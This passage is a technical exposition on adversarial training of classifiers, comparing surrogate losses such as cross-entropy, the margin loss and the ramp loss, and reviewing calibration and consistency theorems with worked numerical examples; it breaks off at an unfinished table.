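Ordinary adversarial training can ignore the second part because of a 1966 theorem by John Danskin, which Volkan Cevher cited in a talk on his work with Robey and colleagues. If the attacker maximises the same loss that the classifier minimises, and has a unique best point, the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope with that point held fixed. This is because a small move away from a maximum doesn't change the loss to first order.

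This argument fails if the altered image $x^*$ maximises the margin loss, because a small change to $x^*$ can still change the cross-entropy. BETA training still holds $x^*$ fixed, so its updates need not follow the true slope of its objective. Leaving out the second part may often be harmless under the maximum norm. If every pixel of $x^*$ is at its limit, a small change in the parameters usually leaves it there, and the second part is zero.

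*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) shows how to estimate the second part by running the attack at slightly different parameters and comparing the altered images. In its adversarial training experiment, the attacker still maximises cross-entropy.

Sharing one loss doesn't remove every difficulty either. Cevher's example is a game with payoff $\theta\eta$, where the attacker chooses $\eta$ between −1 and 1. At $\theta=0$ every $\eta$ is a best attack. If the attacker chooses $\eta=1$, the classifier's gradient step lowers $\theta$, but the worst-case payoff is $|\theta|$, which increases whether $\theta$ goes up or down.

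### Extensions to other attackers

The thesis repeats the paper's experimental results unchanged. It leaves to future work whether the BETA attack converges and how many training examples BETA training needs.

*Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (Xie, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division of roles to an adversary that changes the network's parameters instead of its inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under small parameter changes, which tends to improve accuracy on new data. The adversary must choose one change for all examples, so the sizes of the margin losses also affect its choice. For example, a change that gives two examples margin losses of 5.0 and −1.0 has a higher total than one that gives both 0.3, but it causes one error instead of two.

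Xie and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a lower bound on the 0-1 loss, such as the hyperbolic tangent of the margin loss. In this example the totals become 0.24 and 0.58, so the adversary chooses correctly. But a lower bound guarantees only some errors, not the largest possible number. If one change gives margin losses of 3.0 and −0.5 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.1, the totals are 0.53 and 0.20, and the adversary again chooses the change that causes fewer errors, one instead of two.

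Their experiments measured ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the new method averaged 95.88% or 95.93% over five networks, depending on the lower bound, compared with 95.78% for SAM. On CIFAR-100, it averaged about 78.8%, compared with 78.52% for SAM. They also smoothed the maximum over classes, but subtracted $\ln(m)/\mu$, where $m$ is the number of classes, to make the result a true lower bound.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also argued for a non-zero-sum game, between a language model that rewrites requests and another that answers them. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This changes the attacker's objective, for a reason unrelated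 to surrogate losses, whereas BETA changes only how the attacker pursues the same objective.

### What an upper bound guarantees

Robey and colleagues justify the classifier's loss by saying that cross-entropy is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. This is false with natural logarithms. In their own example, output B is an error, so its 0-1 loss is 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.71. Using base-2 logarithms, which divides the cross-entropy by $\ln 2$, makes the inequality true and gives 1.03 for output B. This rescaling doesn't change which network has the lowest average cross-entropy.

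The repaired bound also holds for ordinary adversarial training. Let $x^*$ be the point with the highest margin loss. Then

$$
\ell_{01}(\theta;x,y)
\;\le\; \frac{L_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(z_\theta(x^*),y\big)}{\ln 2}
\;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(z_\theta(x'),y\big).
$$

If any point within the attack radius is misclassified, then $x^*$ is too, and the cross-entropy at $x^*$ is at least $\ln 2$. The highest cross-entropy within the radius is at least as large. In the linear example with three classes, the cross-entropy is 0.92 at $x^*$ and 0.97 at its maximum, both above $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

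The paper's abstract therefore overstates the problem when it says that using a surrogate loss for both attacker and classifier "voids all guarantees" of robustness. The cross-entropy attacker can miss errors, so counting its successes can understate the number of errors. But if the loss it reaches is the true maximum, that value still gives an upper bound on the number of errors. Replacing the cross-entropy attacker with the margin attacker makes the bound tighter.

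An upper bound on the errors is weaker than the claim by Gao and colleagues that the trained network has the largest adversarial accuracy in its class. A low enough bound would prove that claim. With $N$ examples, an average cross-entropy below $\ln(2)/N$ means that the network makes no errors. Above that level, a network with a lower bound may still make more errors than another.

An upper bound on the 0-1 loss can be lower for a network that makes more errors, and the margin loss provides an example. In a class with bounded parameters and inputs, the margin loss never falls below some number $-M$, so $1+L_{\mathrm{cw}}/M$ is never negative and is at least 1 on every error. It is therefore an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, and it has the same minimiser as the margin loss. For the five-point data with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, we can take $M=2$. The average of this bound is then 0.85 for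 the network $x-1$, which gets two examples wrong under attack, and 0.90 for $x-0.5$, which gets none wrong. If cross-entropy does better than the margin loss, the reason must be something other than being an upper bound.

### Cross-entropy on the five examples

The five examples have two classes, so the test applies equally to BETA training and to ordinary adversarial training on cross-entropy. For a positive slope $w$, the average worst-case cross-entropy of $g(x)=wx+b$ is

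$$
R_{\mathrm{ce}}(w,b)=\frac{3\ln\big(1+e^{0.3w+b}\big)+2\ln\big(1+e^{-(0.7w+b)}\big)}{5}.
$$

At the best bias for a given slope, a steeper slope would lower the average further, so the minimiser has the largest slope allowed. If the best bias is within its limit, it satisfies

$$
3e^{w}e^{2b}+e^{0.3w}e^{b}-2=0 .
$$

The table gives the minimiser for four limits on the size of $w$ and $b$. The network predicts class 1 above the threshold, and it classifies all five examples correctly under attack if the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.7.

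| Limit | $w$ | $b$ | Threshold | Average cross-entropy | Largest error rate the bound allows | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.582 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | −1.34 | 0.67 | 0.499 | 72% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | −2.29 | 0.57 | 0.362 | 52% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | −5.23 | 0.52 | 0.124 | 18% | 100% |

Cross-entropy fails with a limit of 1, just as the margin loss does, but selects a fully robust network with a limit of 2. The upper bound doesn't explain this success, because at a limit of 2 it still allows an error rate of 72%. The bound proves that there are no errors only when the limit reaches 10, where it falls below 20%, or one example in five.

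The reason is how much each loss falls as the margin grows. When the bias is set so that the two class 1 examples tie under attack, lowering it slightly raises the cross-entropy of each at a rate of 1/2, or 1 in total. It also lowers the cross-entropy of the three class 2 examples, at a rate that depends on their margin. With a limit of 1, that margin is 0.4 and the total rate is 1.20, so giving up the class 1 examples lowers the total cross-entropy. With a limit of 2, the margin is 0.8 and the total rate is only 0.93, so giving them up raises it. The increase and decrease balance at a limit of $\ln(2)/0.4$, or about 1.73.

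The margin loss has the same slope everywhere, so the corresponding rates are always 3 and 2. Doubling all the logits doubles every margin loss and leaves the ranking of the networks unchanged. Cross-entropy is close to $\ln 2+L_{\mathrm{cw}}/2$ when the logits are small, so in a small box it has the same fault as the margin loss. With larger logits, additional margin on examples that are already safe reduces cross-entropy less and less.

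If some network in the class classifies every example correctly under attack, minimising cross-entropy over a large enough box also yields such a network. Multiplying the first network's logits by a large number brings its average cross-entropy under attack below $\ln(2)/N$, so the minimiser's average is also below that bound and it misclassifies none of the examples.

This reasoning no longer applies when no network classifies every example correctly. If a sixth example, of class 2, is added at 1.0, the best networks classify five of the six correctly under attack, with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Cross-entropy is lowest at $w\approx3.27$ and $b\approx-2.60$, which puts the threshold at 0.80. The new example is still misclassified there, and under attack so are both class 1 examples. Adversarial accuracy is therefore 50%, against a possible 83%. Every box with a limit above 3.27 contains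 this minimum, so enlarging the box further does not change the result.

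## The case for losses calibrated to adversarial error

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate, but minimizing it on the six examples yields a network that misclassifies half of them under attack. Bao and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, that minimizing a training loss should also minimize the adversarial 0-1 loss. Few common losses meet this requirement, and the margin loss does not.

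### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent for a distribution of examples if every sequence of functions whose average loss approaches its lowest possible value also has an error rate that approaches its lowest possible value. The loss is consistent without qualification if this holds for every distribution. The definition uses sequences because sometimes no function attains the lowest average loss. For instance, the cross-entropy of a correctly classified example falls towards 0 as the logits grow but never reaches it.

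Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. Suppose there are two classes and the input $x$ belongs to class 1 with probability $\eta$. The average loss of a function $f$ at $x$ is

$$
C_L(f,x,\eta) = \eta\,L(f,x,1) + (1-\eta)\,L(f,x,2),
$$

and $C_L^*(x,\eta)$ is the lowest value that any function achieves there. The loss $L$ is calibrated if for every $\xi>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that

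$$
C_L - C_L^* \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C_{01} - C_{01}^* \le \xi ,
$$

where $C_{01}$ is the same average for the 0-1 loss. Under attack, $L$ is the worst-case loss and $C_{01}$ uses the adversarial 0-1 loss.

In ordinary classification, calibration and consistency over all functions are equivalent, because a function can take its best value at each input independently. This equivalence fails when there is an attacker, because the loss at one input then depends on the scores at nearby inputs. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues note in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that calibration is still necessary for consistency but need not be sufficient.

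Both definitions can be restricted to a class of functions, such as the networks of one architecture, by taking the lowest values within that class. This greatly changes the results for the five examples on a line. Among all functions with scores between −1 and 1, the margin loss is lowest for one that equals −1 below 0.5 and 1 above it, which has a margin of 1 on every example under attack and makes no errors. Linear networks cannot jump from −1 to 1. Among them, the margin loss is lowest for $x-1$, which gets two of the five wrong, a failure that a theorem about all functions would not reveal.

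In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses consistent only within a restricted class did much better than a loss consistent over all functions.

### The margin loss without an attacker

With two classes, let $s = z_1 - z_2$ be the score. The margin is $s$ if the right class is 1 and $-s$ if it is 2, so the average margin loss at an input is

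$$
-\eta s + (1-\eta)s = (1-2\eta)s .
$$

If scores must lie between $-S$ and $S$, this is lowest at $s=S$ when class 1 is likelier and at $s=-S$ when class 2 is. Minimizing the margin loss therefore picks the likelier class. A score on the wrong side has a loss at least $S\,|1-2\eta|$ higher than the best score's and raises the error rate by $|1-2\eta|$, so the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by $S$.

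Without the bound, an ever larger score at one input could lower the average without limit while the prediction at another stayed wrong.

With three classes, the margin loss can fail even when scores are bounded. Suppose the classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at some input. Three equal logits give a margin loss of 0 whichever class is right. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 favour the likeliest class, with a margin loss of −1 if it is right and 1 if either of the others is. The average is

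$$
0.4\cdot(-1) + 0.3\cdot 1 + 0.3\cdot 1 = 0.2 .
$$

The loss is therefore lower for the tie than for the best prediction, and no other logits give a lower loss than the tie. If the leading class has probability $p$ and leads by $s$, the average margin loss is at least $(1-2p)s$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below one half. Minimizing the margin loss leads to predicting the most likely class only when that class has more than half of the probability. Cross-entropy avoids this problem, since it is lowest when the softmax probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the most likely class leads by $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29.

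Zhong shows that the problem extends to every convex loss that depends only on the margin and never rises with it. With more than two classes, such a loss can be at its minimum while the error rate is still 50 percentage points above its own minimum. This can happen when two of three classes each have probability one half and the third has probability zero. At any input, the margins of the first two classes add up to at most zero, because each class's margin is at most its logit minus the other's. Since the loss is convex and never rises with the margin, its average is at least its value at a margin of zero, and equal logits attain that value. If a fixed rule for breaking ties chooses the third class, every prediction is wrong, although half could have been right. This argument doesn't need a lower bound on the loss, so it covers the margin loss.

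### Equal labels and scores near zero

An attacker creates a similar problem with only two classes. Suppose again that the only input is 0.5, both labels are equally likely, and the attack radius is 0.1. The average worst-case margin loss is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores within reach, so it is 0 for every constant score and positive otherwise. A constant score of 1 always predicts class 1 and is wrong half the time, which is the lowest possible error. The score $s(x)=0.01(x-0.5)$ has an average loss of 0.001, but it changes sign at 0.5, so the attacker can cause an error whichever label is right, and the adversarial error is 100%. Shrinking the slope while keeping it positive brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, but the error stays at 100%. These scores all belong to the linear networks of the five-example case, so the margin loss is uncalibrated in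 that fixed-structure class as well as over all functions.

Any other convex loss has the same weakness. Write the loss as a function $\varphi$ of the margin that never rises as the margin grows, and let $a$ be the lowest score within reach. The attacker can force a margin of $a$ if the right class is 1, and a margin of $-a$ or less if it is 2. The average loss is then at least

$$
\tfrac12\varphi(a) + \tfrac12\varphi(-a) \ \ge\ \varphi(0),
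$$

where the last step is the definition of convexity. A score of zero attains this minimum, and scores close to zero come arbitrarily near it. The loss gives no reason to keep away from zero, where tiny changes of sign are enough for the attacker.

Few data sets contain the same input with two labels, but the attacker can create the same situation. If one example of class 1 is at 0.45 and one of class 2 is at 0.55, again with a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move both to 0.5, where the two labels are equally likely even though each example's label is certain. Any constant score gets one of the two right and has an average margin loss of 0, the lowest possible. The score $0.01(x-0.5)$ gets neither right and has an average loss of 0.0015. This can happen whenever examples of different classes lie within twice the attack radius of each other.

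The treatment of ties also matters. If a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, a convex loss fails even without an attacker when the labels are equally likely, because a score of zero minimizes it. Meunier and colleagues object to this convention because no convex loss would be consistent under it, even in ordinary classification. They assign a score of zero to class 1 instead. The example with the sloping score works under either convention.

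### Which losses the negative theorems rule out

Bao and colleagues studied linear models whose weight vector has length 1, with inputs in the unit ball. An attacker who can move an input by a Euclidean distance of $\gamma$ can lower the margin by $\gamma$, so an example counts as an error if its margin is $\gamma$ or less. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this class. When the labels are close to evenly split, a convex loss has a low average for scores near the decision boundary, which the attacker can flip.

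Their 2020 paper contained two mistakes, which they corrected in a corrigendum. One was in the definition of calibration, which compared the loss at an input with the lowest value at any input instead of the lowest value at that same input. The two differ, for example, when the input has length 0.05 and the radius is 0.1. Every linear model of this kind fails there, so the lowest possible error at that input is 100%, although it is much lower elsewhere. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) call the older version pseudo-calibration and show that the two definitions of the lowest adversarial error agree if the class has, for every input, one function that is positive throughout the attack radius and one that is negative throughout it.

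The other mistake was the claim that calibration always implies consistency, which Awasthi and colleagues refuted with a counterexample. The theorem about convex losses still holds after both corrections.

Awasthi and colleagues also extended the theorem beyond linear models, to functions that apply ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights of length 1, and add a bias of size up to $G$. If $G$ exceeds $1+\gamma$, no convex loss computed on the unaltered input is calibrated for adversarial error. They proved a more general result for the worst-case losses of adversarial training. If the underlying loss is convex and never rises with the margin, its worst-case version is not calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and, for each input, a function that is positive and one that is negative throughout the attack radius. Networks with one hidden ReLU layer form such a class,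 provided each input vector's length exceeds the attack radius. So do the linear networks with a bias from the five-example case, since they include the constants −1, 0 and 1.

Meunier and colleagues worked with all measurable functions and ruled out both convex losses and losses that equal a constant plus an odd function, meaning one that changes sign when its argument does. Examples of the second kind are the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and a ramp that falls linearly from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1. When both labels are equally likely, such a loss has the same average at every score, so scores near zero are as good as any others.

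All of these theorems assume a loss that is never negative. The margin loss can fall without limit, so as stated they don't cover it. They do once the scores are bounded, as they are in a fixed-structure class. If no score exceeds $S$ in size, then adding $S$ to the margin loss gives

$$
S - m = \max(S-m,\,0),
$$

which is a hinge loss: convex, never negative and never rising with the margin. Over all functions, cutting scores off at $-S$ and $S$ never raises this hinge loss and never changes a prediction. Minimising it over all functions therefore amounts to minimising the margin loss over all functions with scores in that range, and the theorems about convex losses carry over.

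### The ramp loss

The way out is a loss whose average at equal labels is higher at a score of zero than further away. The ramp loss has this property. For a constant $\rho>0$ and a margin $m$, it is

$$
\ell_\rho(m) = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1-m/\rho)\big).
$$

The $\rho$-margin loss, as several of the papers call it, equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly as the margin grows, and equals 0 once the margin reaches $\rho$. Meunier and colleagues proposed a related family of losses, made by shifting a sigmoid or a centred ramp to the right, so that a correct prediction needs some margin before its loss becomes small.

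The table gives the average loss when both labels are equally likely and the score is constant within the attack radius.

| Loss | Score 0 | Score 0.1 | Score 1 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, $-m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.813 | 1.549 |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m})$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.551 |
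| Ramp loss with $\rho=1$ | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When both labels are equally likely, the expected cross-entropy is lowest at a score of zero, while the expected margin loss and plain sigmoid loss are the same at every score. Of the losses considered here, only the shifted sigmoid and the ramp loss have a lower expected value away from zero.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this property decides the matter over all functions. Let $\varphi$ be continuous, never negative and never rising, and let it tend to zero as the margin grows. Then its worst-case version is consistent for adversarial error, on every distribution with two classes, if and only if

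$$
\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\varphi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha) \;<\; \varphi(0).
$$

This confirmed a conjecture of Meunier and colleagues, who had shown that their shifted losses are calibrated but could not prove them consistent. The condition suffices because it keeps the best scores at least a fixed distance from zero ($\rho$ for the ramp loss), whatever the label probabilities.

A much shorter argument also works for the ramp loss. The worst-case ramp loss of an example is never below its adversarial 0-1 loss. If we replace any classifier's scores by $\rho$ where it predicts class 1 and $-\rho$ where it predicts class 2, every margin becomes $\rho$ or $-\rho$, so the ramp loss equals the 0-1 loss. The lowest average ramp loss therefore equals the lowest adversarial error, and a function whose ramp loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an adversarial error within one percentage point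 of the minimum.

The ramp loss also fixes the problem in the three-class example. With $\rho=1$, equal logits give an expected loss of 1, while a lead of 1 for the most likely class gives 0.6, the lowest possible error rate. Zhong proves that with any number of classes and no attacker, the excess error over all functions is at most the excess ramp loss.

Awasthi and colleagues show that a ramp loss computed on unaltered inputs can be calibrated for adversarial error if the ramp is wide enough. In their ReLU class with no limit on the bias, this holds exactly when the width $\rho$ is greater than the attack radius. A narrower ramp reaches its minimum at scores that the attacker can flip. Bao and colleagues illustrate the effect of calibration with linear classifiers in two dimensions and an attack radius of 0.1. Training on a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of the examples close enough to the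 boundary for an attack to succeed, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss, although the hinge-trained classifier made fewer errors on unaltered inputs.

These calibrated losses are much harder to optimise. The ramp loss is not convex, and it is flat wherever the margin is negative or above $\rho$. In the five-example problem with $\rho=0.2$, the fully robust network $x-0.5$ has a margin of 0.2 on every example under attack, so its ramp loss is 0. But gradient descent that starts from $x-1$ never moves, because the margins there are 0.7 on three examples and −0.3 on the other two, and the ramp is flat at both values. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, though often a tiny one. At a margin of −5 its slope has magnitude 0.0025, against 0.99 for cross-entropy, so badly misclassified examples have almost no influence on training.

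### The ramp loss in a fixed architecture

The short argument for the ramp loss replaces a classifier's scores with $\rho$ and $-\rho$. A network's scores can't take only these two values, because they change continuously with the input and the architecture limits how quickly. So the ramp loss can fail in a fixed-structure class even though it is consistent over all functions.

On the five examples, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, the margins of the two classes under attack add up to at most 0.4. With $\rho=1$, a fully robust network therefore has an average ramp loss above 0.76. The constant score −1 has a loss of 0 on the three class 2 examples and 1 on the other two. Its average of 0.4 is the lowest any of these networks can achieve, although it is right on only 60% of the examples. On finite data, a small enough $\rho$ prevents a less accurate network from having the lowest loss.

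Awasthi and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no continuous function of the margin is consistent for adversarial error over linear models with weight vectors of length 1. This holds when the loss is evaluated at the unaltered input. It also holds when the loss is evaluated at the worst point within the radius, provided the loss never rises with the margin. The theorem again assumes a non-negative loss, but it covers the margin loss because margins in this class are bounded, so adding a constant makes that loss non-negative.

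They demonstrated the problem with points spread evenly around the unit circle and an attack radius of about 0.71. The right half belongs to class 1 and the left half to class 2, except that points in the upper left quarter belong to class 1 with probability 1/4. The most robust linear classifier points at an angle of 45 degrees and has an adversarial error of 50.0%. Training on the hinge loss gives an angle of about 8 degrees and an error of 52.6%. Using a ramp loss that is calibrated in the older sense doesn't help, since it gives almost the same classifier, with the same error to one decimal place. Both classifiers have an error only about 2.6 percentage points above the best, but their directions are off by about 37 degrees.

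In another experiment, a linear classifier could classify every point correctly under attack, with a margin of 0.109 against a radius of 0.1. The hinge loss, the logistic loss, the sigmoid loss and one ramp loss still led to errors of 7.0% to 7.8%. A different ramp loss, which is zero for the perfect classifier, led to no errors. Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated loss is consistent within a class if some function in the class has no adversarial error and the class also contains a function that minimises the surrogate loss over all functions. Calibration is needed as well, since a convex loss whose minimum in the class was also zero left an error of 11.1%.

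Zhong measures how far a class falls short of the second condition. The minimizability gap is the lowest average loss in the class, minus the average of the lowest losses that the class can achieve at each input separately. For linear networks whose bias may be as large as $B$, two classes and the worst-case ramp loss, the result is

$$
\text{excess adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess ramp loss} + \text{gap}}{\min(1,\,B/\rho)} .
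$$

In the five-example case with $\rho=1$, a constant score of 1 or −1 has zero ramp loss at any one input, so the gap is 0.4. The network with the lowest ramp loss has no excess loss, and the bound allows it an excess error of 40 percentage points. This equals the actual shortfall, so the bound can't be improved here. Zhong's positive result doesn't contradict the theorem that no continuous loss is consistent, because on some distributions the gap is large and a minimal ramp loss then guarantees little. Zhong notes that one cannot hope to estimate the gap from data.

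### Distributions on which convex losses work

The theorems against convex losses show only that each such loss fails on some distribution. If the two classes lie more than twice the attack radius apart, some function makes no errors under attack. Meunier and colleagues prove that in this case every loss calibrated for ordinary classification is also consistent under attack over the class of all functions. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss qualify. The five examples satisfy the condition, since the classes are 0.6 apart and the radius is 0.1. The margin loss fails on them because of the architecture, not because it is convex.

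*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) covers two overlapping classes whose inputs have a probability density. It shows that a convex loss that satisfies the earlier assumptions and is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same here if every classifier between them is also optimal.

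Whether minimizing a convex loss finds the best classifier can depend on the attack radius, as two bell curves of equal width show. Suppose class 1 has mean 0, class 2 has mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a radius of 0.5, the best classifier has a threshold at 1 and an adversarial error of 30.9%. No other classifier is optimal, so minimizing a convex loss finds it. With a radius of 1.2, the same threshold has an error of 57.9%, and predicting one class everywhere is better, with an error of 50%. Either class gives that error, so there are two different optimal classifiers. A convex loss can then approach its minimum through scores near zero that the attacker can flip at will. The optimal classifier stops being unique when the radius reaches half the distance between the means. For two bell curves with the same mean and different widths, it is unique at every radius.

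The margin loss behaves the same way if the scores are bounded and the functions are otherwise unrestricted, by the argument about cut-off scores. Frank also cites a distribution for which the best classifier is unique without an attacker but not unique at any positive radius. It is not yet known which well-behaved distributions guarantee uniqueness, even for small radii.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, adds rates. Suppose that after the attacker has moved the inputs as harmfully as possible, the probability of class 1 differs from one half by at least $\alpha$ at every input. Let $C_\varphi^*(\eta)$ be the lowest average loss at an input where class 1 has probability $\eta$. Then

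$$
\text{excess adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess worst-case loss}}{\varphi(0)-C_\varphi^*(\tfrac12-\alpha)} .
$$

One of Frank's examples spreads the inputs over two intervals separated by at least twice the radius. Class 1 has probability 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on the other, so $\alpha$ is 1/4. The excess error is then at most 20 times the excess loss for cross-entropy, and at most 5.2 times for the margin loss with scores between −1 and 1.

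The condition is hard to check because it concerns the data after the attack. The labels of the examples at 0.45 and 0.55 are certain before the attack, but the attacker can make them evenly split. When no such $\alpha$ exists but the optimal classifier is still unique, Frank proves a weaker bound that also covers convex losses. For the two equally wide bell curves, this bound gets worse as the radius approaches half the distance between the means.

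These results cover two classes and all measurable functions. For restricted classes, Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if the label probabilities stay away from one half. Zhong turns this into bounds for the hinge loss with linear models and with networks that have one hidden layer, and also proves bounds for more than two classes under attack. All of these bounds include the minimizability gap. On the five examples, the gap for the hinge loss $\max(1-m,0)$ is 0.7, so Zhong's bound permits an excess error of up to 70 percentage points at the minimum of the loss, while the actual excess is 40 points.

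## Conditions under which a margin loss gives the largest adversarial accuracy

The calibration theorems require one loss to work for every distribution. On a single finite data set, a margin loss can give the largest adversarial accuracy if its form and settings suit the data. Gao and colleagues also make their claim for finite data sets, but the five examples on a line refute it. The claim is true under each of the four conditions below. The proofs are original except where a source is named.

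Consider $N$ examples and a class of networks with one fixed structure, whose parameters $\theta$ lie in a box. Let $M_i(\theta)$ be the worst-case margin loss of example $i$, so its worst-case margin is $-M_i(\theta)$. By the sign property, the network classifies example $i$ correctly under attack exactly when $M_i(\theta)<0$. Each $M_i$ is continuous in $\theta$, so the objectives built from these losses below all have a minimiser.

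### Minimising the largest loss

The average lets large margins on some examples pay for errors on others. Replacing it with the maximum prevents this:

$$
\min_\theta\ \max_{i}\ M_i(\theta).
$$

If some network in the class classifies every example correctly under attack, so does every network that minimises the largest margin loss. The robust network's losses are all negative, and a minimiser's largest loss is no higher than the robust network's, so the minimiser's losses are all negative too. If the minimum is zero or more, no network in the class is robust on every example.

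On the five examples, the worst-case margins of the two classes add up to at most 0.4, so the smaller one can't exceed 0.2. Only $g(x)=x-0.5$ reaches 0.2, and it makes no errors. The three class 2 examples no longer outweigh the two class 1 examples, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many examples share a loss.

The guarantee no longer applies if every network gets at least one example wrong under attack. Suppose we add one class 1 example at 0.8 and two class 2 examples at 1.0, for a total of eight, and restrict altered inputs to between 0 and 1. A linear score can't be negative at 0.2, positive at 0.8 and negative at 1.0, so the best networks get six of the eight right under attack, or 75%. One of these networks is $x-0.5$.

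Minimising the largest loss gives a far worse result. With a slope $w\ge 0$, the worst-case losses include $w+b$ for the examples at 1.0 and $-(0.7w+b)$ for those at 0.8. Their average is $0.15w$, so the larger is at least zero, and it equals zero only when $w=b=0$. Negative slopes always give a positive largest loss. The only minimiser is therefore $g=0$, which gives a tie at every input and has an adversarial accuracy of 0%.

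### Clipping the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner put a floor under their attack objective so that the attacker would stop once an error was secure enough. In training, the same floor stops the reward for margins that are already large enough. The objective is

$$
\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(M_i(\theta),\,-\kappa\big), \qquad \kappa>0 .
$$

If some network has a worst-case margin of at least $\kappa$ on every example, every minimiser of the average loss has 100% adversarial accuracy. That network's average loss is $-\kappa$, and no term can be lower, so a minimiser must also have $-\kappa$ in every term, which means a margin of at least $\kappa$ on every example. A network whose average loss is less than $\kappa/N$ above the minimum also makes no errors, because each of its terms is below $-\kappa+\kappa=0$.

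The table shows the network that the clipped loss selects on the five examples, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1.

| $\kappa$ | Selected network | Worst-case margin, class 2 | Worst-case margin, class 1 | Average clipped loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $x-0.5$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 100% |
| 0.3 | $x-0.6$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.22 | 100% |
| 0.5 | $x-0.8$ | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.26 | 60% |

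The guarantee covers $\kappa$ only up to 0.2, the largest margin that a network can have on all five examples, but clipping still works for larger $\kappa$ below 0.4. Lowering the bias moves margin from class 1 to class 2, which reduces the loss until the class 2 margin reaches $\kappa$. The class 1 margin is then $0.4-\kappa$, which is positive when $\kappa$ is below 0.4. When $\kappa$ is 0.7 or more, the floor has no effect and the minimiser is $x-1$ again.

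At $\kappa=0$ the guarantee fails in a different way. A network with all logits equal has a margin loss of 0 on every example, which is the lowest possible value, so the network minimises the loss but has an adversarial accuracy of 0%. An attacker can use $\kappa=0$ because a tie is enough for an attack, but correct classification requires the true class to have a strictly larger logit than every other class.

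Clipping also fails on the eight examples, where no network is robust on all of them. Apart from a constant, the clipped margin loss is a hinge loss,

$$
\max(M_i,-\kappa)=\max(\kappa+M_i,\,0)-\kappa ,
$$

and the penalty for an error keeps growing with its size. With $\kappa=0.2$, the two errors of $x-0.5$ cost 0.5 each, while the three errors of the constant score −0.2 cost only 0.2 each. The averages are −0.025 and −0.05, so the constant wins, although its adversarial accuracy is 62.5% instead of 75%. Changing $\kappa$ doesn't help, because every positive value selects a constant negative score.

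### The ramp loss on a finite data set

The remedy is to limit the penalty as well as the reward. The worst-case ramp loss does this by clipping the worst-case margin loss between $-\rho$ and 0, then rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

Let $\theta^\circ$ be a network with the largest adversarial accuracy in the class. Such a network exists because the data set is finite. Choose $\rho>0$ no larger than the smallest worst-case margin of $\theta^\circ$ on the examples it gets right. Then every minimiser of the average ramp loss has the largest adversarial accuracy, even if no network can get every example right.

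For the proof, let $R_\rho$ be the average worst-case ramp loss and $\hat\theta$ a minimiser. Then

$$
1-\mathrm{AA}(\hat\theta)\ \le\ R_\rho(\hat\theta)\ \le\ R_\rho(\theta^\circ)\ =\ 1-\mathrm{AA}(\theta^\circ).
$$

The first step holds because the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, an inequality also used by Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. The second holds because $\hat\theta$ is a minimiser. The last holds because, by the choice of $\rho$, $\theta^\circ$ has a ramp loss of 0 on each example it gets right and 1 on the rest. So $\hat\theta$ is at least as accurate under attack as $\theta^\circ$, and no network in the class is more accurate.

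Approximately minimizing the average ramp loss is again enough. Adversarial accuracy on $N$ examples changes in steps of $1/N$, so any network whose loss is less than $1/N$ above the minimum also has the largest adversarial accuracy.

The table compares the objectives on both data sets.

| Objective | Five examples: network | Adversarial accuracy | Eight examples: network | Adversarial accuracy |
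|---|---|---|---|---|
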